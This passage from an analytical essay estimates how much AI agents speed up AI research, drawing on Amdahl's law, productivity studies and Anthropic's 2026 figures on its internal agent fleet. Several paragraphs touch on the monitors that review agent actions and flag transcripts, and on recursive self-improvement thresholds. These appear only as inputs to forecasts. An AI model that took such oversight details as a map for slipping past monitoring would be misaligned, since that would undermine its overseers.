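| 10 copies at 100 times human speed | 200 | 316 | 501 | 1,000 |

These outputs assume that everything a copy does speeds up. If 30% of its work is waiting, then by Amdahl's law a tenfold increase in thinking speed makes it only 2.7 times as productive. The 100 fast copies then produce 27 units instead of 100, fewer than the 32 units the 1,000 slow copies produce if the laboratory can run all their experiments at once.

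The exponent λ also determines whether an operator should trade copies for speed. By Steinhardt's rule, one copy at k² times the speed replaces k³ copies, so the trade multiplies research output by k² ÷ k^(3λ), which is a gain only if λ is below two-thirds. Under Dean's assumptions about 2027 chips, the best of the three ways to run 1,000 chips also depends on λ. If λ is below about 0.41, running 1,000 copies at the highest speed produces the most research. Between about 0.41 and 0.92, the best option is 75,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, and above that range it is 440,000 copies at the lowest speed.

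It is hard to find the right exponent from past growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model by the economist Charles Jones:

rate of new improvements = (research effort)^λ × (existing level of technology)^(1 − β)

Here β measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithmic efficiency rises. Efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. When growth is steady, researchers can estimate only the ratio λ ÷ β from the data, which equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.

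That result fits λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.5 equally well. If a laboratory suddenly had 100 times as many researchers, progress would at first be 100 times faster under the first pair of values and 10 times faster under the second.

Other researchers, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at the research group Forethought, have tried to specify how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce progress. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone can know the right formula yet, because it depends on how AI researchers differ from human ones. Copies of one model could raise λ by sharing notes faster than people do, or lower it by all having the same ideas. The exponent in a takeoff model is therefore largely a judgement, so it is worth trying several values.

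### Work that can't be divided

Some long calculations that look sequential can be done in parallel. One person needs 999,999 additions, one after another, to add a million numbers, but 500,000 helpers can add them in pairs, keep pairing the results, and have the total after 20 rounds.

In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle designed so that adding more computers wouldn't speed up the solution. The solver had to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed and very large number, and do the same to the result about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needs the previous answer, so the steps must be done in order, though faster hardware can shorten each one. Rivest expected the puzzle to last about 35 years. In 2019 the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it after about three and a half years on one ordinary processor, and a separate team with specially designed circuits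 needed only about two months.

Rivest could skip nearly all the squarings because he knew the divisor's two prime factors. So whether a task must be done step by step can depend on what the solver knows.

Theorists have identified a class of problems, called P-complete, that probably can't be divided thoroughly among many processors. One example is computing the output of a large circuit of logic gates, in which each gate needs results from earlier gates. If even one P-complete problem could be divided this way, so could every problem that a single computer can solve efficiently. Most theorists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

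Research is rarely as strictly sequential as Rivest's puzzle, since a laboratory can prepare for an experiment's possible results before the experiment finishes. But the number of copies needed grows quickly. If each experiment has ten plausible outcomes, preparing for all of them takes 10 copies, planning two experiments ahead takes 100, and planning three ahead takes 1,000. Training a model is closer to the puzzle, because each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one.

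### The multipliers in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes the pace of research with a multiplier that compares algorithmic progress with what human researchers would achieve alone. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, recalls that it has AI systems speeding up software progress by 1.5 times in early 2026. The multiplier reaches 4 in March 2027, when the fictional company's AI coders run at 30 times human speed. It reaches about 50 that September, when 300,000 AI copies run at 50 times human speed.

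Amdahl's law gives a rough check on these numbers. Thinking 30 times as fast as humans produces a progress multiple of 4 if about 78% of the work speeds up, which is plausible for a project that is mostly coding. Thinking 50 times as fast can produce a multiple of 50 only if all of the work speeds up. But in *AI 2027*, the company is badly short of compute for experiments in September. A multiple of 50 is consistent with that shortage only if the AI researchers learn much more from each experiment than people would. The scenario assumes they do, because by then each copy is a better AI researcher than any human. The multiple of 50 therefore depends more on research judgement than on thinking speed.

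An AI company's experiments share its chips with all its other work. Dean expects the leading company to use 35% of its computing power for experiments by late 2027 and only 5% to 10% for running the AI researchers. He also expects its total computing power to grow about 3.4 times per year. Even with that growth, researchers who became 30 times faster within a year would have far less experiment compute for each hour of thought. Experiments already use more compute than final training runs, which took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

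The multipliers also apply only to algorithmic progress, but AI systems improve through larger training runs too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5. If overall progress is the growth of the product of the two on a logarithmic scale, making algorithmic progress 4 times faster makes overall progress about 2.3 times faster, and making it 50 times faster makes overall progress about 22 times faster.

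Lifland says the team's takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of milestones but mainly explained their reasoning, and they didn't copy its results exactly into the story. Making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have required a lot of rewriting, so they changed little. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had also moved his median date later by the time they published. The 4 and the 50 are best read as considered guesses, and the agreement of one of them with Amdahl's law doesn't confirm it.

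### How speed could matter more than these limits suggest

A fast thinker can use extra thought to avoid experiments. Suppose the AI system in the 100-day project does ten times as much thinking as the people did. At 50 times human speed, the thinking takes 14 days. If better planning halves the time spent on experiments, the project takes 29 days, which is less than the 30-day minimum that Amdahl's law gave for infinitely fast thinking. If better planning cuts the experiments to 6 days, the project takes 20 days, a 5-fold speedup.

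This works only if the AI system is good at choosing experiments, and there is some evidence of that. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which the Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Better decisions in a test may not save many experiments in practice, but the trend supports this argument.

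Much of the remaining waiting comes from tools that were built for people. A programmer who works for an hour between test runs has little reason to shorten a ten-minute test suite. In the earlier bug-fix example, a copy that thought 20 times faster than the person finished only 2.7 times faster because it had to wait for two test runs. If AI coders first rebuilt the tests to take one minute, the copy would finish in 4 minutes, 15 times faster than the person with the original tests.

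Better AI systems can also relieve the shortage of compute by bringing in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening at individual AI companies, even if the effect on the whole economy is still small. Adding compute this way is slower than rewriting a test suite, because someone has to build the chips and data centres.

### How speed could matter less

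Better algorithms may be of little use without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others which found that past algorithmic improvements helped large models more than small ones. To show where this could lead, they give a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute) × training compute

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of training compute. Raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to a million adds nothing. Even infinitely fast researchers would then have to wait for new chips. The real relationship is surely less severe, but even a milder limit would lower every progress multiple that assumes fixed hardware.

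AI systems may also speed up only the parts of AI development that are easy to check. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI systems make one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half. This is Amdahl's law applied to costs instead of days, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to produce growth spurts that fade as the neglected process comes to account for most of the cost. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient, however quickly someone rewrites it.

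The argument for large gains seems strongest for software tools, where fast workers can remove their own delays. It is weaker for a training run that lasts months, because nobody can see the result until the run ends.

### Code written and software shipped

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one stage of a job becomes much faster. It studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues review before merging it.

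The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after first using AI tools, relative to developers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising, doubling after about nine months of use. The company as a whole came close to its target only in the tenth month.

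By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but output per person had only doubled. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did.

The review results support both sides. Review became a bottleneck, but the company partly relieved it by automating reviews, and the share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. That flat rate is reassuring, though it wouldn't reveal code that works now but will be hard to change later. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues think its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

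In a much larger sample, the gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

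| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A forecaster would report a gain of 17 times by measuring lines of code, but only 1.3 times by counting finished versions. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how easily AI output can replace the human effort that follows it. At a value of 1, enough AI output could make up for any shortage of human effort, but at 0.25 it can't. If AI output and human effort start with equal weight at a single stage, even unlimited AI output raises that stage's result by only 26%.

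Releases probably understate the gain somewhat, because a team can put more improvements into each release without releasing more often. But in four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared from mid-2025 onward, while total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use, which includes the code AI laboratories use for research.

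### The pace of work at Anthropic

AI companies report a similar gap between activity and progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says the company's internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. It also says the model is far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. In July, Anthropic similarly concluded that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI.

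According to the system card for Opus 5.5, external testing supported the same conclusion. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days to assess whether it would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. One task was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR wasn't paid, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version, so the check was not fully independent.

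Other measures from the same company are much higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, made them about 4 times as productive. They also cite the company's report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

These numbers can be consistent with less than a doubling. A 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose labour keeps that weight, compute stays the same, and each can partly replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 1). Quadrupling labour then raises research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times. The survey answer is probably also too high, since people tend to overestimate how much these tools help them. Anthropic's finding is compatible with the 1.5 that *AI 2027* gave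 for early 2026, but also with no acceleration, so it doesn't confirm that figure.

There is some evidence of faster progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's scores for its own models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. If the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points per year, a factor of 1.86. This estimate depends on where the analyst places the break and on a small number of models. The increase includes gains from any source, such as larger training runs, so it doesn't conflict with the system card's narrower claim about acceleration due to AI.

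### Whether faster research speeds up the next round

A progress multiple can grow over time if better AI systems make AI research faster, and that research produces still better systems. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this loop would accelerate progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. The condition is:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

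They estimate the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown at matching rates. The last term is about 6.5 when capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means that multiplying training compute by 10 adds about 15 points. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

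To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start of this period and use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey for the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The surveyed gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold over the same period.

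A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% per point, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. Each improvement then leads to a second one 0.56 times as large, a third 0.31 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original improvement. If the fourfold survey answer reflects only a 1.6-fold rise in research effort, the product falls to about 0.19 and the total to 1.2.

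Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and they think the gain per point has been rising, so recent gains could be above 15% without the 16-point average showing it. They also note a change that the average mostly misses. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests the agents have become much more valuable to OpenAI, although the company hasn't said how small the share was at the start.

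How soon each round of improvement arrives depends on the whole development process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI ability and the faster research that results, and allows for some of the potential gain to be lost. Suppose one round takes six months: two of thinking and coding, three of training, and one of testing and release. Researchers who think 50 times faster would shorten the round to about four months.

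## A full estimate for a 2026 AI laboratory

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, gives figures on the AI agents that work inside the company. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. That number makes it possible to estimate how many human researchers and engineers one laboratory's agents are equal to, and how fast each agent works.

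### What the estimate counts

The estimate covers software and machine-learning jobs that would take a competent engineer a few minutes to a few hours. Most of the evidence on tokens and failure rates comes from jobs like these. The estimate excludes choosing what to research. Work counts only if a colleague would accept it without redoing it.

It also assumes that each agent is one copy writing one stream of text, which may be wrong if an agent can start helpers. Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that many of the 30,000 agents are short-lived. A system that examines the agents' records after the fact flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the rate at one or two per 1,000. That implies 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. Since 30,000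 agents work about 5 million hours a week in total, each transcript covers only 3 to 6 minutes on average. Long jobs may fill several transcripts, and the system may also watch other platforms, but the agents don't seem to be working like 30,000 researchers with a project each.

The number of agents per employee is also surprisingly high. If Anthropic has 3,000 researchers and engineers (an illustrative figure), each would have ten agents running around the clock, or 240 agent-hours a day. At OpenAI, users at the 99th percentile ran a little over 60 agent-hours a day in June. Anthropic's staff may use agents more heavily, but it seems more likely that other agents and automatic processes start a large share of the agents.

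### Tokens per second for the whole fleet

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 53 tokens per second for customers, and Claude Fable 5.1 writes 62. The agents may run on other models, since Anthropic also uses unreleased ones internally. A larger model could be slower, and fast mode could make some agents up to 2.5 times faster. A range of 40 to 90 tokens per second allows for some slowing and some speedup. The geometric mean of 40 and 90 is 60, which is 7 times the usual rate for inner speech.

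Agents write only part of the time, and we can estimate how much from the monitoring figures. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August. If those were all the decisions the 30,000 agents made, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. An agent writing nonstop at 60 tokens per second would produce 4,800 tokens in that time, which is a lot for a decision such as running a command or editing a file. If a typical decision takes 500 to 3,000 tokens, including reasoning, the agent writes for 8 to 50 of the 80 seconds.

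That puts the share of time the agent spends generating tokens at about 10% to 60%, with a midpoint near 25%. It spends the rest reading or waiting for tests, experiments, or the monitor that checks every action before it happens. If Anthropic analysed only some of the decisions, the share would be higher. In the WorkOS coding test, agents averaged 28 to 39 tokens per second over whole runs, which also suggests a share in the upper part of the range, though a research agent probably waits longer for experiments.

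The central figures give:

30,000 agents × 60 tokens per second × 0.25 = 450,000 tokens per second

Leaving out the waiting would give 1.8 million.

### From tokens to people

The next step is to divide by the number of tokens that equal an hour of one person's work. The inner-speech rate of 500 tokens per minute comes to 30,000 an hour. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 on software tasks range from 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour a person would need. The table applies these rates to the fleet before adjusting for failed work.

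| Tokens per hour of human work | People equalled, agents writing nonstop | People equalled, agents writing 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (inner speech) | 216,000 | 54,000 |
| 50,000 (central value used below) | 129,600 | 32,400 |
| 100,000 (GPT-5, fewest tokens) | 64,800 | 16,200 |
| 1 million (GPT-5, most tokens) | 6,480 | 1,620 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 33, because 1 million is 33 times 30,000. The machines are the same in both rows, but the number of model tokens assumed to do the work of one token of human thought rises from 1 in the top row to 33 in the bottom row.

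Some of that gap is probably a counting error. The 450,000 tokens per second include only tokens that the agents write, but the GPT-5 figures seem to include text that the model reads. If GPT-5 wrote only 2% of the million tokens, it wrote 20,000 per hour of human work. The bottom row would then rise to 324,000 people for agents writing nonstop, which is more than the inner-speech row shows.

METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people, which helps narrow the estimate of how many tokens an agent writes per hour of human work. At 60 tokens per second, an agent takes 69 minutes to write 250,000 tokens, slightly longer than the person's hour. It takes under 3 minutes to write 10,000 tokens, a tenth of GPT-5's lowest total. The estimate therefore uses a range of 10,000 to 250,000 written tokens per hour of human work, with a geometric midpoint of 50,000. At the midpoint,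 the fleet attempts as much work as 32,400 people.

Each agent then writes for 14 minutes to do an hour of human work, so it works about 4 times as fast as a person. With waiting included, it takes 56 minutes, which is barely faster. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, since a person would also have to wait for many of the same experiments. If agents in the laboratory are several times faster even with waiting included, they either spend more of their time writing or need fewer tokens than assumed here, and the fleet does the work of more people than this estimate gives.

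### Failed work and review

Agents fail at many of the jobs they attempt. In *GDPval*, professionals judged GPT-5's work to be at least as good as a human expert's 39% of the time. Newer models do better, and a laboratory gives its agents many jobs that they can do reliably, but research also includes jobs that nobody has done before. It seems reasonable to assume that a colleague would accept 30% to 80% of the agents' work. The midpoint is about 50%, which reduces the estimate from 32,400 people to 16,200.

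Someone also has to find out which half of the agents' work is good. In *GDPval*, reviewing a task took 27% as long as doing it. At that rate, checking everything the agents attempt would keep 8,700 people busy at any moment, which would require about 26,000 people working eight-hour days. Epoch AI estimated that all the frontier laboratories combined had around 10,000 staff in 2025, so Anthropic's employees can't be reviewing the agents' work that thoroughly. Either automatic checks must handle most of it, or people must read only the final results. Even so, The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

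We can subtract review time from what the agents contribute. For every hour of work they attempt, half an hour's worth is acceptable and thorough review takes 0.27 hours, which leaves 0.23 hours, or 46% of the accepted work. This share would be higher if automatic checks replaced most human review, and lower if accepted work sat unused because nobody had time for it. We use a range of 25% to 80%, and the midpoint of about 45% reduces the estimate from 16,200 people to about 7,300.

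These people would work around the clock, as the agents do. The same work would take three times as many people working eight-hour days, or about 22,000.

### Combining the ranges

Multiplying all the pessimistic values gives 130 people, and multiplying all the optimistic ones gives about 370,000. Both are very unlikely, because five separate guesses would all have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a logarithmic scale gives a more sensible range:

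1. Divide the high value of each input by its low value.
2. Take the logarithm of each ratio (base 10) and square it.
3. Add the squares and take the square root of the total. Here it is 1.77.
4. Raise 10 to that power. The result, about 58, is the ratio between the high and low ends of the answer.

The square root of 58 is about 7.6, so the range runs from 7,300 ÷ 7.6 to 7,300 × 7.6, or roughly 1,000 to 56,000 people. If each input has a 90% chance of falling within its range, and the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the answer has about a 90% chance of falling within this range.

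| Input | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second while writing | 40 | 60 | 90 | 2.25 | 4% |
| Share of time spent writing | 10% | 25% | 60% | 6 | 19% |
| Tokens written per hour of human work | 10,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 | 25 | 63% |
| Share of work accepted | 30% | 50% | 80% | 2.7 | 6% |
| Share left after review | 25% | 45% | 80% | 3.2 | 8% |

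The last column shows each input's square as a share of the total of the squares. Tokens per hour of human work account for 63%, so that is the input to measure first. If we knew it was exactly 50,000, the estimate would narrow to between about 2,100 and 25,000 people. Knowing the serial speed exactly would hardly help, because it would reduce the ratio of the high end to the low end only from 58 to 54.

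A laboratory could measure the tokens fairly cheaply. It would pick a few hundred finished jobs at random, count all the tokens its agents wrote for each one, and pay engineers to do some of the same jobs while being timed. Asking staff to guess how long the jobs would have taken a person is cheaper, but people are bad at estimating this.

The inputs are probably not fully independent. A difficult job takes more tokens, fails more often and needs closer review, and all three reduce the number of people. The true range is therefore somewhat wider than the calculated one, and for difficult work the number is probably below the central figure.

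### Comparing the result with Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's research and engineering its models do, suggests a smaller workforce. It rates tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did 26% of the work at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 (AI does large parts of the work under close direction) or above, and none was at level 5.

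If the illustrative 3,000 staff did the remaining 74% of the work, the agents' 26% would equal the work of about 1,050 more people on the same hours. Also crediting the agents with half of the work at level 3 would raise this to about 4,100. The estimate is 22,000 people working eight-hour days, with a range of about 3,000 to 170,000, so the figures from the index fall near the bottom of the range or below it.

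The two measures differ somewhat because the index rates how tasks get done, which need not reflect how much work there is. Agents also do a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as running an analysis 50 times with small changes. This work uses tokens and may pass review, but it adds much less to research than the same number of hours from a person who can choose what to work on. So 22,000 probably overstates the number of useful extra researchers.

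Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure. On average, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If all 3,000 employees were 12 times as productive, the gain would equal 33,000 extra people. But the answers came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

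A gain of 12 times is also hard to reconcile with the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if staff worked about 5 times faster. By that guess, staff working 12 times faster should have much more than doubled the pace. METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data, found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

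The estimate in this section implies a somewhat smaller acceleration. Adding 22,000 people to 3,000 multiplies labour by 8.3. If labour has a third of the weight in research and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't change, research effort doubles. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. The low end of the range gives 1.1 times and the high end 2.2. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, which would make progress about 1.7 times as fast from AI alone.

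The estimate fits METR's finding, but almost any other estimate would too, because a 58-fold range in the number of workers changes the predicted pace by only a factor of two. METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. To avoid helping other developers move faster, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

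Anthropic's public position has shifted too. In September it said its measures showed no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. By early November, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), it said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, was less definite, writing that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

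### How to state the result

A number of workers needs a date as well as a unit, because the use of agents grows so fast. At OpenAI, the median researcher's output tokens rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. An estimate for August could therefore be well out of date by the end of the year. A complete statement would be:

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal research platform. On software and machine-learning jobs that take a competent engineer up to a few hours, they did about as much work as 7,000 people working around the clock (90% range 1,000 to 56,000), or about 22,000 people working eight-hour days (3,000 to 170,000). The estimates include only work that a colleague would accept without redoing it, after subtracting the time people spend on review. Each agent wrote about 60 tokens per second, roughly 4 times as fast as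 a person while it was writing and about as fast as a person when waiting is included.
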